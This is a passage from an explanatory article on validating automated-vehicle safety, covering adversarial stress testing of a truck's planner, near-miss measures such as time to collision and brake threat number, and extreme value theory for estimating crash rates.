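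The method is still only an idea for public roads. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used it to reduce the distance a team must drive. A route has so many relevant features that calculating reliable weights would itself take a lot of road data.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way to make a controller fail. A second program, called the adversary, adds a disturbance at each step of a simulation and receives more reward for disturbances that are more likely to occur. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary receives a penalty that increases with the smallest distance between the vehicles. It therefore learns to bring the vehicles closer together and to cause collisions with more likely disturbances.

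*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a commercial self-driving system for trucks. The system plans its path with rules and mathematical optimisation instead of a learned controller, but the search needs only its inputs and outputs. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the adversary changes where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The researchers assumed that ordinary errors in the distance ahead had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance.

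They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which starts with random disturbances, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them and repeats the process with new disturbances from the model.

None of 2,000 runs with random disturbances ended in a collision. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and diffusion-based sampling did so in 3.1%. The searches found weaknesses that random testing had missed.

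These percentages measure how well each search finds collisions, not how often the truck would crash. Changing only the adversary's learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.0001, raised the share of training runs with a collision from 3% to 96%, while the truck's software stayed the same. Only the random runs put an upper bound on how often collisions occur. There were none in 2,000 runs, so the bound is 0.15% for this scenario and the assumed sensor errors.

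The researchers could turn the search results into a failure frequency only if they knew how likely the search was to produce each run and the search covered every way the truck could fail. Adaptive stress testing tends to concentrate on one type of failure. Warner and colleagues found that the disturbances it generated followed similar patterns, while diffusion-based sampling found more varied and more likely failures. Their study does not estimate a collision probability, despite its title.

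The searches are more useful for repairs. The researchers grouped 300 failures from adaptive stress testing into three typical patterns of disturbance. Each pattern again caused collisions in the same scenario and in similar ones, which gives engineers a repeatable fault to investigate. The researchers have not yet tested whether errors from real sensors would cause the same collisions.

### Measuring near misses

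The 300 runs from diffusion-based sampling included nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. In ordinary driving, near misses are far more common than crashes, so a short test can include many near misses and no crashes.

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind a truck and approaching it at 10 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds. Another measure is the braking needed to avoid contact, which is 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s² if the truck keeps a steady speed. Dividing this by the car's maximum braking, say 8 m/s², gives a brake threat number of 0.31. At 1, the car must brake as hard as it can to avoid the collision, and above 1, braking alone cannot prevent it.

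The two measures can rank situations differently. With one second to collision, a car closing at 2 m/s needs to brake at only 1 m/s², while a car closing at 20 m/s needs 10 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of traffic safety measures, points out that a count of near misses doesn't show how likely a crash is. Researchers estimate that likelihood using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for events more extreme than any in the data. For example, engineers can use it to design a sea wall that must last 100 years when they have only ten years of sea-level measurements.

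One approach, called block maxima, uses only the highest value in each period, such as a day of driving. Another, called peaks over threshold, uses every near miss above a chosen level, which wastes less data when several occur on the same day. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold follow approximately the same family of curves:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ).

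Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets how quickly very large ones become rare. A negative ξ means there is a maximum possible value, while a positive ξ makes extreme values relatively common. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Shorter times to collision are more dangerous, so researchers reverse the sign before fitting the curve. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does this for intersections, treats a value of zero as a crash, and scales the result from the observation period to a full year.

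Suppose a car drives 10,000 km and has 100 separate near misses with a brake threat number above 0.5, none of which reaches 1. A collision then corresponds to an excess of 0.5 over that threshold. If the middle row below is the best fit, the other two rows are close to the limits of the range consistent with the data.

| ξ | σ | Chance that a near miss reaches 1 | Expected distance per collision |
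|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.013% | 780,000 km |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.67% | 15,000 km |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.7% | 5,800 km |

The three curves look similar over the range of the data, but their predicted collision rates differ by a factor of more than 100. Allowing for uncertainty in both ξ and σ, the 95% upper bound is about three collisions per 10,000 km. The team could have claimed the same bound just from driving 10,000 km without a collision. The bound would fall to about 1.6 if the team could justify fixing ξ at 0, and recording many more near misses would also help.

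### A 250,000 km field test

Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, applied the method to 250,000 km of driving by trained test drivers. He estimated how often the drivers would have rear-end collisions and compared the result with crash statistics. Driving that distance without a collision would by itself support a rate of at most one collision per 83,000 km.

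The estimates based on required braking agreed reasonably well with the crash statistics, while those based on time to collision did less well. The results also depended on the threshold. When Åsljung fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events, the test drivers seemed significantly safer than average, which he considered plausible because they were trained. But if the same data can make the drivers look either average or unusually safe, a team needs to decide in advance how it will choose the threshold.

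In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) combine several criteria to choose the threshold. They use brake threat numbers from Volvo test vehicles to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals.

A team with no crashes in its data can at least check whether its model predicts near misses that were not used to fit it. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with sensor data from Waymo cars. Its model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones. If the same error extended to collisions, the model would also predict too many crashes.

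### Crashes with causes that near misses lack

Extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is often reasonable for rear-end collisions. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that the same braking by the car in front can lead to a near miss or a crash, depending on how quickly and hard the driver behind brakes. However, near misses among attentive drivers are little help in estimating how often a driver falls asleep and doesn't brake at all.

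Learned controllers can have a similar gap. For example, a controller might sometimes brake late, causing one collision per million kilometres, a rate correctly estimated from its near misses. It might also fail to recognise an overturned truck once every 50,000 km and hit it at full speed. The true collision rate would then be about one every 48,000 km. A 20,000 km test would have a 67% chance of not including such a truck, and no number of late-braking near misses would reveal the problem.

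The recording equipment can hide the same fault. If a team calculates brake threat numbers from the car's own sensors, an object that the sensors miss doesn't appear in the data, even if the car passes within centimetres of it. Safety drivers also cut some near misses short by intervening. Åsljung lists sensor errors as an open problem and notes that researchers still need to validate the method for automated vehicles, since humans drove all the cars in his field test.

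Near misses can still give an early warning after release. In a later thesis, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung used a fictional development project to compare monitoring near misses with waiting for safety events, and found that monitoring significantly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system. For this purpose, a team only needs to recognise that near misses have become more frequent or more severe, without predicting exactly how many crashes will follow.
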